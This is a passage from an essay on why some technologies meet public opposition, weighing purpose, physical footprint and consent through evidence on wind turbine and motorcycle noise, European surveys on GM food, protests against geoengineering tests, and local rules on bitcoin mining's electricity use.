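It is also unclear how much of the difference is due to the money. Most or all of the people who profited had helped decide to put up the turbines and could stop them. One respondent reported switching off a turbine when it got too loud for him or a neighbor. Those who profited were also younger and better educated than other respondents and more often worked at home, and van den Berg and colleagues describe them as "healthy farmers" who make their living from the land. People who expected to hate the noise would probably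 not have invested.

The survey also contains some evidence about purpose. Respondents rated turbines on pairs of opposite words, and their answers fell into two clusters, one about looks (such as pretty or ugly) and one about usefulness (such as necessary or unnecessary). On average, people considered turbines useful but ugly. At the same sound level, a one-point worse score for usefulness was associated with 1.9 times the odds of annoyance, and a one-point worse score for looks with 2.6 times the odds. The margins of error overlap, so looks may not matter more than usefulness, but annoyance is clearly linked to opinions about looks as well as usefulness.

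The turbines' useful purpose did not make their noise easy to live with, either. More than half of respondents viewed wind turbines in general positively and only 14% negatively, but turbine sound annoyed them more than plane, car or train noise generally annoys people at the same sound level. The likely reasons are physical. Three-quarters of those who could hear the turbines described a swishing or lashing sound, which rises and falls as the blades turn, and turbines don't quiet down at night as roads do.

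### Changing opinions without changing the sound

If a survey finds that people who dislike turbines are more annoyed by them, the dislike may be increasing the annoyance, or people kept awake by turbines may have come to dislike them. Fields gave a similar warning about all five attitudes. For example, a resident who finds the noise unbearable might conclude that somebody must be able to do something about it. Experiments can show whether opinions affect annoyance at all.

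*Relation Between Annoyance Reactions and Attitude to Source of Annoyance* (Jonsson and Sorensen, 1970) describes two experiments in Sweden. In the laboratory, 266 sociology students heard a recording of two military aircraft taking off, at about 90 dBA, and imagined living near the airfield. Some were told beforehand that the air command understood the residents' problems and would do all it could to reduce the noise. Others were told that it was uninterested and considered the residents overwrought. A control group was told neither. Of those told the command was considerate, 39% judged the disturbance serious or considerable, compared with 76% of the control group and 90% of those told it was indifferent. For truck noise, the corresponding shares were 63%, 89% and 98%.

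These effects are large, but the answers measured more than annoyance. The researchers had defined "serious disturbance" from aircraft as meaning that the airfield must move, and "considerable disturbance" as meaning that someone must limit the traffic. They also mentioned that the answers might help decide what noise level was acceptable. A student who believed that the command was already working on the problem had less reason to demand that the airfield move, however unpleasant the recording was. The aircraft had the same purpose in both stories, so the experiment tested the effect of the operator's conduct.

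The other experiment involved people who lived with aircraft noise. The researchers randomly chose some of them to receive a questionnaire full of leading questions in favor of aviation, followed by a thank-you letter with what the paper calls a "propaganda leaflet". When interviewers visited 20 to 40 days later, 54% of the 90 people in this group were disturbed by the noise, compared with 79% of 86 people who had received nothing. In the first group, 28% wanted to move away, compared with 54% in the second.

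Of the noise experiments, this one comes closest to changing people's view of a purpose, because the material promoted aviation itself. But the paper doesn't describe the leaflet's arguments, so the leaflet may have worked by making aviation seem safer or the airfield's managers seem more considerate. It is also unclear how long the effect would last. Wang and colleagues cite Hong Kong research by Lam and others in which noise control measures improved residents' attitudes only temporarily.

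Later experiments tested whether annoyance depends on how the people in charge of a noise treat those who hear it. *The social side of noise annoyance* (Maris, 2008) treats hearing someone else's noise as a social experience, summed up as "You expose Me". In one experiment by Maris and three colleagues, students did a reading task while aircraft sound played at either 50 or 70 dBA. Some had a say beforehand in what they would hear, while others were only told. At 70 dBA, having a say reduced average annoyance to about the level in the 50 dBA group, even though the sound had 100 times as much energy. At 50 dBA, it made no difference. Whether students had a say explained at most 9% of the variation in annoyance, because annoyance varied widely even among students treated the same way.

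A follow-up with 90 students tested the effect of unfair treatment on annoyance. The experimenter promised some of them a choice of birdsong, radio or aircraft sound, read their written choice, and then played aircraft sound anyway without an apology or explanation. These students were more annoyed than those who had been told to expect aircraft sound. Disappointment may explain part of the difference, since someone who has been looking forward to birdsong will probably find aircraft sound worse.

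So opinions can change annoyance, at least in the short run. But the opinions researchers have changed most cleanly are about how considerate or fair the operator is, and none of these experiments tested the same sound with two different purposes.

### Motorcycles on summer weekends

The most recent evidence concerns motorcycle noise, which many people consider pointless. For *Motorcycle Noise Annoyance in Residential Areas Along Popular Leisure Routes*, Schreckenberg, Benz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 493 residents in five parts of southwest Germany. Motorcycle noise highly annoyed 46.5% of them and car noise 18.4%, although motorcycles made up less than a tenth of the traffic in four of the five areas. Only about a fifth of those invited took part, and annoyed residents may have been more likely to respond.

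A subsample of 213 people also rated their annoyance on a phone app several times a day, while roadside equipment measured the noise from each type of vehicle. On weekends, a quarter of people were highly annoyed when motorcycle noise averaged about 52 dB over an hour. Car noise had to average about 68 dB, which is 40 times the sound energy, to have the same effect.

Residents who considered motorcyclists reckless, dangerous or disrespectful were more annoyed by motorcycle noise, and this attitude predicted annoyance better than general sensitivity to noise. But motorcycles also sound different. Their noise starts loud and stops quickly, and it is sharper and rougher than its average level indicates. Residents named high revs during acceleration as the most annoying feature, which is both a physical property of the sound and a sign of how someone is riding. Schreckenberg and colleagues also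 acknowledge that the annoyance may have come before the attitude.

Comparing motorcycle noise on weekdays and weekends avoids some of these problems. It highly annoyed a quarter of people at about 62 dB on weekdays and about 52 dB on weekends, while the level for cars hardly changed. The vehicles and their purpose were much the same on both. Residents may expect peace on a Sunday, or they may just spend more of the day at home and in the garden.

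Schreckenberg and colleagues also discuss a 2020 ban on the loudest motorcycles in Austria's Reutte region. Average noise on summer Sundays fell by only 2 dB, yet the share of highly annoyed residents halved to 29%. Residents may have appreciated that someone had finally acted. But the ban targeted the loudest motorcycles, whose absence people would notice more than the change in average noise suggests, and the pandemic had also reduced traffic.

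### Complaints about a hum

A neighbor of a data center or bitcoin mine who complains about noise that an inspector considers low may be objecting to the noise itself rather than to AI or bitcoin. A fifth of the Dutch residents who did not profit from wind turbines were rather or very annoyed by turbine noise at 35 to 40 dBA, even though most people there approved of wind power. Like turbines, cooling fans that run all night give neighbors no relief after dark, so an annoyance curve based on road traffic could understate how annoying the fans are, whatever people think of the computers inside.

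The sound level still matters a great deal. In the Dutch study, each additional decibel raised the odds of annoyance by about 18%, after adjusting for age, sex and profit. Jonsson and Sorensen doubted that changing people's attitudes could do much to reduce annoyance at a nearly unbearable noise. So a company that installs quieter fans should expect fewer annoyed neighbors, even if their opinions of its business stay the same.

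The experiments suggest that the same fans would bother people more if the company had ignored them or broken a promise. They don't show that a yearly payment would have the same effect that turbine ownership seems to, because a farmer can stop a turbine, and a payment wouldn't let neighbors switch off a data center. Whether the computers' purpose matters is still an open question. A researcher could test this by playing people one recording of fans and telling some that it came from a hospital's data center and others that it came from a bitcoin mine, with the same owner and the same record of handling complaints.

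Counting complaints would not show whether the same noise annoys people more when they dislike its source. Fields points to at least four surveys in which people of higher social status were more likely to take public action against noise, although across the review as a whole status had little effect on annoyance. If two towns found the same hum equally annoying, the one with more lawyers and retired executives might still send more people to the county meeting.

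## Why did genetically modified crops and tiny geoengineering tests meet strong opposition?

Pollsters have come closer than noise researchers to testing the effect of purpose on its own, because genetic modification is one technique with many uses. Scientists can use much the same methods of moving genes into living things to make insulin, protect maize from insects or give food more protein. People should oppose every use if they object to the technique, but only some if they object to particular purposes.

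### Six uses of one technique

In late 1996 the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion poll, surveyed people about biotechnology in all 15 countries then in the EU. It interviewed more than 16,000 people, according to *Unease over biotechnology* (Arthur, 1997). The poll covered genetic tests for inherited diseases, medicines made by bacteria that carry human genes, insect-resistant crops, modified laboratory animals, modified food, and animals modified to provide organs for human transplants. Respondents judged whether each application was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged.

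George Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, and an international team published the first analysis in *Nature* as *Europe ambivalent on biotechnology* (1997). The team concluded that people support an application of biotechnology only if they think it is useful, and that they will then accept some risk if they have no moral objection. If they do have a moral objection, they will not support the application, however useful or safe they think it is. Przestalski, Suchocki and Twardowski (1998), in *Biotechnologia w opinii mieszkańców krajów Unii Europejskiej*, set out these conclusions and compare them with the figures for each country.

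Dutch attitudes to genetically modified medicines illustrate how people can tolerate risk. In the Netherlands, 72% of people thought these medicines risky, yet 89% thought them useful, both the highest figures in the EU. People considered modified food less useful than the medicines and more morally objectionable. Outside Austria, which was unusually hostile to nearly everything in the survey, no more than 22% of people in any country had moral objections to the medicines. In Denmark, Sweden and Austria, more than half had moral objections to the food.

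The evidence for a moral veto is weaker than it sounds. Of the three judgments, moral acceptability correlated most strongly with encouragement, according to Times Higher Education's *Ethical sheep and moral maize*, but the two questions are nearly the same. Someone who doesn't want to encourage modified food will readily agree that it is morally unacceptable, whatever their original objection. Przestalski and colleagues also found that opponents of modified food often outnumbered moral objectors by more than ten percentage points, and by 21 in Italy, so many opponents must have had some other reason.

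Objections to using animal organs are hard to explain by purpose alone. Few purposes are better than saving the life of someone who needs a heart, yet in ten of the 15 countries, more than half of people had moral objections to altering animals for transplants.

### What the 1999 survey added

The 1999 Eurobarometer survey again covered biotechnology, this time with seven uses. In *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, Gaskell (2000) grouped people by their yes-or-no answers on whether a use was beneficial, risky, moral and worth encouraging. Only three of the 16 possible combinations were common. Supporters considered a use beneficial, safe and moral. Risk-tolerant supporters agreed, except that they thought it risky. Opponents thought it useless, risky and immoral. Hardly anyone wanted to encourage a use that they considered useless or wrong.

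The table shows opponents as a share of everyone who gave one of these three combinations of answers.

| Use | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests | 7% | 8% |
| Medicines made by modified bacteria | 9% | 13% |
| Modified bacteria to clean up oil or chemicals | not asked | 15% |
| Insect-resistant crops | 21% | 34% |
| Modified food | 39% | 53% |

Consistent opponents of modified food made up 24% of all Europeans. The 53% figure is higher because it excludes everyone who skipped a question or gave a less common combination of answers.

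The gap between medicine and food does not isolate the effect of purpose, because the technique differed too. The question about medicines described bacteria and gave insulin for diabetics as an example. Those bacteria live in a sealed tank and make a drug that doctors already knew well, while a modified crop grows in an open field and is eaten. Someone who worried only about physical exposure would therefore also prefer the medicine.

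The oil-cleaning bacteria make a better comparison. They are modified microbes released into the open, where nobody can collect them again, so a person worried about escape should like them less than a crop. Yet only 15% of respondents opposed the bacteria, while 34% opposed the crops. Nobody eats the bacteria, which may account for part of the difference, but the gap is still some of the best evidence in the survey that purpose matters.

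However, Europeans gave moderate support to cloning human cells to replace a patient's diseased ones, but rejected cloning sheep for milk that could be made into medicines. Both purposes were medical, so people were also judging the procedure and the living thing it would be done to.

### Missing benefit or perceived risk?

Experts who considered modified food safe usually concluded that the public had misjudged the risks. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) draws a different conclusion from the same 1999 data. The study sorted 4,524 people by whether they agreed that modified food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed a risk to future generations.

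| | Share of sample | Would encourage modified food |
|---|---|---|
| See benefit and no risk | 14% | 81% |
| See benefit and risk | 18% | 52% |
| See neither | 6% | 27% |
| See risk and no benefit | 62% | 17% |

Compare people who agree about the risk. Among those who saw one, support was 35 points higher if they also saw a benefit. Now compare people who saw no benefit. Those who thought the food harmless were only 10 points more favorable than those who thought it risky. Reassurance about safety would seem to have little to offer the largest group, since they had no reason to want the food in the first place. Gaskell and colleagues point to mobile phones, which people kept buying despite reports that they might damage the brain, because phones were useful. (People could also choose not to buy one, which was harder with unlabeled food.)

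This is what we would expect if a technology's purpose can provoke opposition by offering people too little benefit. I find the table more persuasive than the statistical model built on it, in which risk mattered less to people who saw less benefit. That interaction was real but tiny, raising the share of variation in support that the model explained from 27.0% to 27.3%.

The bigger difficulty is that low perceived benefit may be a result of opposition rather than its cause. A person who dislikes modified food for any reason may deny that it has benefits, as the affect heuristic would predict. Przestalski and colleagues had already suggested that fear of a use makes it seem less useful, because the 1996 respondents ranked the six uses in exactly opposite orders for usefulness and risk. One survey can't settle the direction of cause. In the later surveys for *Social acceptance of genetic engineering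 technology*, perceived benefit again had a larger effect on acceptance than perceived risk or trust, as in Gaskell's work, but these surveys have the same problem.

### What people asked in focus groups

Between 1998 and 2000, a team led by Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, ran 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain for a project known as PABE. The team wanted to hear what people would ask if left to talk, rather than have them choose from a survey's fixed answers. The findings appeared in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001).

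The main question in every group was whether modified food was needed. Participants could not see why countries with full supermarkets needed it. One joked that people would agree to try modification if tomatoes faced extinction. Participants also asked who would gain, and thought biotechnology companies and food manufacturers would, while consumers and the environment bore the risk. Marris and colleagues list other questions they raised, including who had decided to develop the crops, why nobody had told the public before the food reached the shops, and who would be responsible if something went wrong.

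Participants cared whether the crops would help people who deserved it, such as patients or poor farmers abroad, not only whether they would benefit themselves. This conflicts with the common explanation that Europeans would accept modified food once it offered shoppers a lower price or better nutrition. Participants considered feeding the hungry a worthy aim, but it didn't win them over because they took the industry's talk of it for a marketing ploy.

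Wynne and his co-authors argued that officials had misunderstood these concerns. Officials and scientists tended to assume that people who worried about the crops either didn't know the science and needed educating, or had separate ethical concerns that called for an ethics committee. The participants did know little about gene transfer, but their worries mostly didn't depend on it. They took for granted that no test could reveal every long-term effect. If some harm is unforeseeable, it makes sense to ask what purpose the risk serves before accepting it, and officials who respond with another safety study treat that question as a misunderstanding of the risk.

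Part of the PABE evidence concerns institutions more than purpose. Participants relied most on what they knew of companies' and regulators' past conduct, and they saw the British government's handling of mad cow disease as typical. Wynne told Inf'OGM's *Perceptions publiques des OGM* (2002) that the conflict came from how institutions handled these questions, not from the technology. Much of what participants liked about modified medicines also had little to do with curing people. They believed that regulators tested drugs more strictly, that doctors explained the side effects, and that a patient could stop taking them.

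There are two reasons for caution about Wynne's argument. Focus groups can show what people say but not how many think it, as Gaskell and colleagues acknowledge about their own. The PABE groups also raised much the same questions in all five countries, so those questions can't explain why opposition to modified food was so much higher in France than in Spain. The 1999 survey put opponents at 65% in France and 30% in Spain, on the same basis as the table above.

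Knowledge was also relevant. In the 1999 data, each additional correct answer on a ten-question biology quiz was associated with about 12% lower odds of seeing risk without benefit rather than seeing both. Nanowerk reports that in a 2010 survey of Europeans, opponents of genetically modified food outnumbered supporters three to one, and their main concern was safety, ahead of missing benefits and unnaturalness. Wynne could reply that questionnaires about risk lead people to answer in terms of risk.

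### Britain's national debate

In the summer of 2003, before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified crops commercially, the British government sponsored a public debate called GM Nation?, with some 600 meetings around the country. More than half of those who took part said Britain should never introduce the crops under any circumstances, according to a BBC report reproduced in GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*.

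The organizers heard much the same views as the PABE researchers. According to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), their report called for "demonstrated benefits to society (not just for producers)" before the crops went ahead, and described widespread mistrust of government and multinational companies. Many participants suspected that ministers had already made up their minds.

But people who spend a summer evening discussing crops are not typical of the public. As soon as the debate ended, its official evaluators commissioned a survey of a representative sample. In that survey, 36% opposed modified food, 13% supported it and about two in five did neither, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). Of the 1,363 people interviewed, 85% thought scientists knew too little about long-term health effects, but 45% thought the crops could benefit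 consumers and 56% thought the same of developing countries, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*.

The two results show that the public meetings were a fair guide to opponents' reasons but a very poor guide to how many opponents there were. The same could be true of any dispute that plays out in public meetings.

### Opponents who would ban it whatever the benefits

American evidence suggests that many opponents of genetically modified crops would reject even a very useful one, so missing benefits are probably not the whole problem. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, surveyed Americans chosen to match the population in gender, age and income. Of these, 64% opposed genetic modification, and 71% of the opponents (45% of the whole sample) agreed that it should be illegal no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks.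 The researchers called this group absolutists, and their answer is typical of a protected value.

Absolutists were also more easily disgusted in general than other people in the survey, and more disgusted by the thought of eating modified food. This disgust is a reaction to the technique, so someone who feels that a foreign gene contaminates a tomato won't feel better on hearing that the gene adds vitamins. The sense that modification is unnatural is also a reaction to the technique, though the evidence on it is more mixed. In the 1999 European survey, 92% of opponents called modified food fundamentally unnatural even if it had benefits, but so did 57% of supporters, who wanted to encourage it anyway.

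Researchers dispute both the absolutism and the role of disgust. In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) reanalyzed the data and reported that perceived harm accounted for 30 times as much of the variation in absolutists' moral judgments as disgust did. On this reading, most people who say that consequences don't matter expect terrible consequences and don't believe a survey question that tells them to imagine otherwise. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2016) rejected the criticism in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*.

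Edward Royzman, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues criticized the measure of disgust. They argued that real disgust involves an urge to keep something out of one's mouth, and that many of the scenes used to measure it are merely creepy. When they measured disgust by this definition, it played no apparent role in opposition to genetically modified food. Opposition was stronger among people who found the unpleasant scenes creepier, a reaction the researchers took as a sign of sensitivity to uncertain threats. They later reported that the thought of modified food mainly makes people worried and suspicious.

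The absolutist answer is easy to reproduce. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, by Inbar, Scott and Rozin, reports that 93% of opponents in France and 87% in Germany gave it. Surveys of this kind can't show whether these opponents would stick to that answer if a modified crop did something they badly wanted. If they would, purpose has little to do with their opposition. But if Royzman's group is right that they are responding to an uncertain threat, they resemble the PABE participants, who might have accepted an unknown risk for a good enough reason.

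### Gene editing and the EU's new rules

Scientists can now edit a plant's own genes without adding any from another species, which ought to reassure people who object to mixing species. The purpose of the edit still seems to matter, though. The 2022 review *Towards social acceptability of genome-edited plants in industrialised countries?* describes a survey of 3,698 people in Austria, Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States about five uses of gene editing. Respondents found resistance to HIV in humans the most acceptable, followed by wheat that resists mildew, pigs that resist a virus, milk without allergens and, last, cattle with faster-growing muscles.

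The pigs and the cattle are the most useful pair to compare because both cases involve editing farm animals that people eat. But respondents may have thought that a healthy pig suffers less than a heavily muscled cow, in which case their answers would reflect concern about the animal's welfare rather than the purpose of the editing.

The old pattern has also lasted. *Public perception and acceptance of biotechnology in agriculture* (2026), a review of research on Poland, describes resistance as strongest to genetically modified food and support as much higher for medicines and vaccines. Support was highest for using microorganisms to clean up pollution and treat wastewater.

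European lawmakers are now writing a similar distinction into law. The European Commission proposed separate rules for plants made with "new genomic techniques" in 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025. The deal exempts edited plants from most of the rules on genetically modified organisms if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. But plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide do not qualify, however small the edit.

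So two plants altered by the same technique and to the same degree can fall under different rules because of what the alteration is for. The rules seem to take purpose into account, but footprint could also explain the difference, since farmers may spray more on a crop that tolerates herbicide. Who gains also remains an issue. Patents were among the hardest parts of the negotiation, and the deal requires companies that want the exemption to disclose their patents in a public database.

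### Three tests with almost no footprint

Genetically modified crops do shed pollen, and people eat them. But a few experiments in solar geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, had so little physical effect that their footprint can hardly explain the opposition to them.

SPICE was a British research project on spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. In 2011 its engineers planned to fly a balloon on a one-kilometer hose above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump about 150 liters of water up it, roughly two bathtubs. The water would have evaporated or fallen as a light drizzle. The engineers wanted to learn how a tethered balloon moves in the wind, so that someone might later fly one at 20 kilometers.

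More than 50 organizations, led by the ETC Group, a technology watchdog, called on the British government to cancel the test. They argued that building the hardware would be a step toward using it and would give governments an excuse to put off cutting emissions. They did not claim that the water was dangerous.

The public body funding SPICE had already asked an independent panel to assess the test. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten reported in 2013 that the panel was satisfied that the team had dealt with the safety risks and complied with regulations. The panel wanted the team to do more to explain the project's purpose, think through its future uses and find out what the public thought. The funders postponed the flight. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, called it off, though the laboratory work continued. He cited the lack of any rules for such experiments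 and a patent application that people involved in the project had made for similar technology.

SCoPEx, a Harvard project, never carried out its planned experiment, which was to release up to two kilograms of chalk dust from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from the Esrange space center in northern Sweden, would only have tested the balloon's instruments and propellers, without releasing anything.

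In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, and three Swedish environmental groups called for the cancellation of Harvard's solar geoengineering test flight in Sweden. They warned that solar geoengineering could have catastrophic consequences and would weaken the effort to cut emissions. They also complained that the researchers had arranged the flight without talking to the Swedish government, Swedish civil society or the Saami. Council members objected to the technique itself as well, saying that trying to dim the sun went against their understanding of how people should live with nature. People make similar objections to genetically modified food. The project's own advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation canceled the flight. Harvard confirmed in 2024 that the project was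 over.

On April 2, 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying a mist of tiny sea-salt particles along the flight deck of the USS *Hornet*, a former aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They were studying how such particles spread, as a step toward brightening ocean clouds to reflect more sunlight. The plume was too small to affect the weather.

The organizers had told few people in advance. *The New York Times* reported that they feared critics would try to stop them. City officials, who learned of the experiment after it started, halted it in May and said it violated the *Hornet*'s lease. Consultants hired by the city then found no measurable health risk to the surrounding community, but in June the city council voted unanimously to keep the experiment shut down. Some residents and council members still doubted its safety, while others objected to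 the secrecy or to geoengineering itself.

### Consent or purpose?

In all three cases, critics complained that nobody had asked the people affected. That may fully explain the opposition, and any experiment conducted without consulting the community would have met the same response. Consent also mattered in the dispute over food. The PABE participants resented having unknowingly eaten modified ingredients, and they trusted medicines partly because patients can refuse them.

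Consent alone doesn't explain the opposition well, because people demand it selectively. Esrange had been launching research balloons for decades, and a flight to check a gondola's propellers would not normally call for a national consultation. Ships and waves put sea salt into the air over San Francisco Bay every day. People thought they had a right to be asked about the tests because of the connection with geoengineering. The demand for consent may therefore be partly a result of the purpose, and treating it as a rival explanation would understate how much purpose matters.

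Consent still seems to matter separately from purpose. SPICE is the best case for examining the two separately because it had public discussion built in. Nick Pidgeon and colleagues ran workshops alongside the project and reported in *Nature Climate Change* in 2013 that almost all participants were willing to let the balloon test go ahead as research, although very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. Alameda's council, presented with a test already under way, did not distinguish between the experiment and its eventual purpose. But the workshop participants were members of the public with no stake in the outcome, while the opponents who stopped or delayed the tests were mostly campaign groups and officials. As with GM Nation?, the views of the most vocal opponents may be a poor guide to what everyone else thinks.

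Opponents objected to the expected effects, such as weaker climate policy or a dangerous dependence on spraying, and to letting a few researchers or patent holders set the direction, not to the goal of a cooler planet. The fear that a much larger project would follow also had some basis. E&E News reported in 2025, based on internal documents, that the Alameda team had hoped to move on to a trial over about 10,000 square kilometers of ocean.

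A similar experiment in Australia met a much milder response than the one in Alameda. In March 2020 Daniel Harrison of Southern Cross University and his colleagues sprayed tiny droplets of seawater from a boat at the Great Barrier Reef, again to learn about brightening clouds. Some opponents of geoengineering criticized the test, but the research continued. The Australians wanted to shade a particular reef that was dying in the heat, the people who would benefit lived nearby, and the wider program had involved the reef's Traditional Owners, the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people with ties to the area. Purpose and consent could explain the milder response equally well. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to announce a test like Alameda's months ahead, with the same global aim, and let the city vote before spraying began.

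## Why was bitcoin mining singled out among heavy users of electricity?

Critics of the geoengineering tests worried about a use that was years away, whereas bitcoin miners already use electricity for a known purpose. Several governments have written rules that name bitcoin mining. These rules suggest that officials were not worried only about electricity, because they could have written a rule about megawatts without mentioning bitcoin.

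### How much electricity mining uses

EIA estimated in 2024 that cryptocurrency mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity, which the Congressional Research Service puts at 25 to 91 terawatt-hours a year. The range is wide because nobody has a full list of mines. EIA based it on a University of Cambridge index, which estimates electricity use from how many guesses the whole bitcoin network makes per second and how efficient its machines might be. As a check, EIA identified 137 mines, found the maximum power draw of 101 of them, and calculated that those 101 would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year if they ran at 80% of that maximum. EIA began a compulsory survey to get better data but withdrew it within weeks, after the industry sued.

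Total electricity use can't explain why bitcoin mining got its own rules first. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that other US data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, nearly twice the highest estimate for mining. Aluminum smelting used less than half the lowest estimate for mining, around 11 terawatt-hours, since US smelters made roughly 750,000 tonnes that year and each tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours.

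Bitcoin mining might have been singled out because it arrived so quickly. The American Public Power Association cites estimates that the US share of the world's bitcoin mining rose from 3.4% in January 2020 to 37.8% two years later. Miners also look for the cheapest power, so they go to small places with hydroelectric dams, where one or two mines can make up a large part of local electricity demand.

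### Plattsburgh's moratorium

On March 15, 2018, Plattsburgh, a small city in upstate New York, became the first in the country to halt new commercial cryptocurrency mining. Its council voted unanimously for an 18-month moratorium, with fines of up to $1,000 a day (American City & County, *Upstate New York city becomes first to place moratorium*). Existing mines could continue. According to Davies (2018), in *Bitcoin Mining Was Just Banned in a Small Town*, the city acted to protect natural resources, residents' health and its "character and direction".

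The dispute had started with electricity bills, although the last of these objections sounds like it is about purpose. Plattsburgh was entitled to a fixed amount of cheap hydropower and had to buy anything more on the open market. When it went over its allowance that winter, all its customers shared the cost. New York's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, estimated that two mining companies had added nearly $10 to the average household's bill for January.

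Suppose a town can buy 100 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour and pays $80 for anything more. Its residents and businesses use 95 megawatts. A 15-megawatt bitcoin mine takes the total to 110, so the town buys 10 megawatts at the higher price and its average cost rises to about $25.50 per megawatt-hour. If the utility spreads the cost evenly, everyone pays 27% more. If it charges the mine for the expensive power, the mine pays $60 per megawatt-hour on average and nobody else's bill changes.

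A 15-megawatt factory would raise bills as much as a mine of the same size, but Plattsburgh's moratorium would not have stopped it. The Public Service Commission came closer to treating equal loads the same way. In the same month, it let municipal utilities charge more to customers that drew over 300 kilowatts and used over 250 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year. The commission had miners in mind, but a dense enough server farm would also meet both thresholds.

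Plattsburgh lifted its moratorium early, in 2019, after arranging for miners to pay for the extra power and adopting rules on their noise, fire safety and waste heat. This is good evidence for the footprint explanation, because the council allowed mining again once it had dealt with the burden, even though its law had named mining as a purpose.

### Special rates in Washington State

Plattsburgh could name mining in its moratorium because it was regulating land. Zoning separates land uses, so a town may allow a clinic on a street and forbid a slaughterhouse there. Electric utilities usually have less freedom. Regulators and courts expect them to group customers by what it costs to serve them, and Washington law requires public utility districts to charge fair and nondiscriminatory rates. A utility can charge miners more if they are expensive or risky to serve, but it would have trouble defending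 a higher rate on the ground that bitcoin is pointless.

Chelan County's utility, which has dams on the Columbia River, first created a rate for any customer that used a lot of electricity per square foot. After bitcoin's price soared in 2017, the utility stopped taking applications from miners, and in December 2018 it adopted a separate rate for cryptocurrency. The new rate also covered similar loads, which the utility described partly by how easily they could move and how much they depended on volatile prices. A server farm with the same demand and a long-term business would have paid a different rate.

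Grant County's utility said that miners had asked for 1,500 megawatts in 2017, when its average load was 600, according to Mondaq's *Cryptocurrency miners irate at energy rate decision*. The miners replied that the utility had inflated the number. After public hearings, the utility created a class of customers called "Evolving Industries". According to the legal research service midpage, it wanted to manage the risks that an industry might take up too much of the county's load (concentration risk), fail as a business, or become unviable because of new regulation. If the utility built substations for miners that then went bankrupt, its other customers would have to pay for the equipment.

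The name of the class doesn't mention bitcoin, but Energy News Digest (2021) describes its rate as applying only to cryptocurrency miners. Microsoft and other technology companies already ran very large data centers at Quincy, in the same county, and had also taken up a good deal of the county's load, but the utility did not put them in the class. Miners were different because they might fail or leave, a risk that has more to do with their business than with their electricity use.

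Under the new schedule, small miners would eventually pay 13.7 cents per kilowatt-hour and large ones 7.9 cents, according to Northwest News Network. The miners estimated that their costs would rise by 295% to 400%, and they sued in federal court. In *Blocktree Props., LLC v. Pub. Util. Dist. No. 2 of Grant Cnty* (2019), the judge refused to block the rate, finding that the miners were unlikely to prove it discriminatory or arbitrary. The court rejected all their claims the following year (Gatto and Mina, 2020, *A Blow To Crypto Miners Disputing Local Energy Rates*). The federal appeals court for the region upheld the decision in March 2021 (Conley, 2021, *9th Circ. Upholds County's New Power Rate For Crypto Miners*).

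The ruling shows that a utility can charge one industry more if it can point to risks the industry brings. It reveals little about what the commissioners thought of bitcoin, because even if they considered it worthless, their lawyers would have advised them to talk about risk.

The miners who stayed eventually used 27 megawatts, according to InvestigateWest's *Why PNW officials are only now deciding how to regulate crypto mining*. That is less than 2% of what the utility said miners had requested. The high rate may have driven the others away, or many of the requests may never have been serious, as the miners said.

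### A gas plant on Seneca Lake

The Greenidge power station, on Seneca Lake in New York's Finger Lakes region, began as a coal plant and closed in 2011. New owners converted it to natural gas and restarted it in 2017 to sell electricity to the grid. By 2020 they were using much of its output to mine bitcoin on site. Residents, winemakers and environmental groups objected to its emissions, its noise, and the warm water it discharged into the lake.

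In June 2022 New York's Department of Environmental Conservation refused to renew the plant's air permit. It found that the emissions conflicted with the state's climate law, and noted that the plant now ran mainly to power its own mining instead of the grid. The plant's purpose mattered because the law allows an agency to approve a project that conflicts with the state's climate targets if there is a good enough justification. The plant would have had a stronger case with the same emissions if it had been keeping homes heated.

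A state judge sent the decision back in November 2024. He agreed that the climate law allowed the department to refuse a permit, but found that the department had not properly considered whether the emissions were justified. A year later, the company and the department settled on a new permit with lower emission limits. As in Plattsburgh, the authorities let the mine continue after reducing its footprint.

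### New York's pause on permits

In November 2022, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a two-year pause on new air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supplied electricity directly to proof-of-work miners. Plants that already had a permit could renew it as long as they didn't use more electricity for mining. The law was narrower than the block on new mines that the Congressional Research Service describes.

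The law therefore applied only to a particular footprint combined with a particular purpose. A miner could still draw power from the grid, and a company could still build a gas plant to run a steelworks or an ordinary data center. According to a draft state report from 2025, 11 mining operators had a combined demand of about 7.7 terawatt-hours a year. Power plants at the mines supplied 1.6 terawatt-hours of that, so the type of arrangement the law restricted provided only about a fifth of the industry's electricity.

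The law named proof-of-work, so it also left out cryptocurrencies that use less power. Ethereum, the network behind the second-largest cryptocurrency, had abandoned proof-of-work two months earlier. It now chooses who adds the next block from among people who put up their own coins as security, and its developers predicted that the change would cut its energy use by 99.5%. Lawmakers singled out a method that was wasteful by design, since extra bitcoin machines don't produce extra coins. If they had disliked cryptocurrency as such, they would have had little reason to spare Ethereum.

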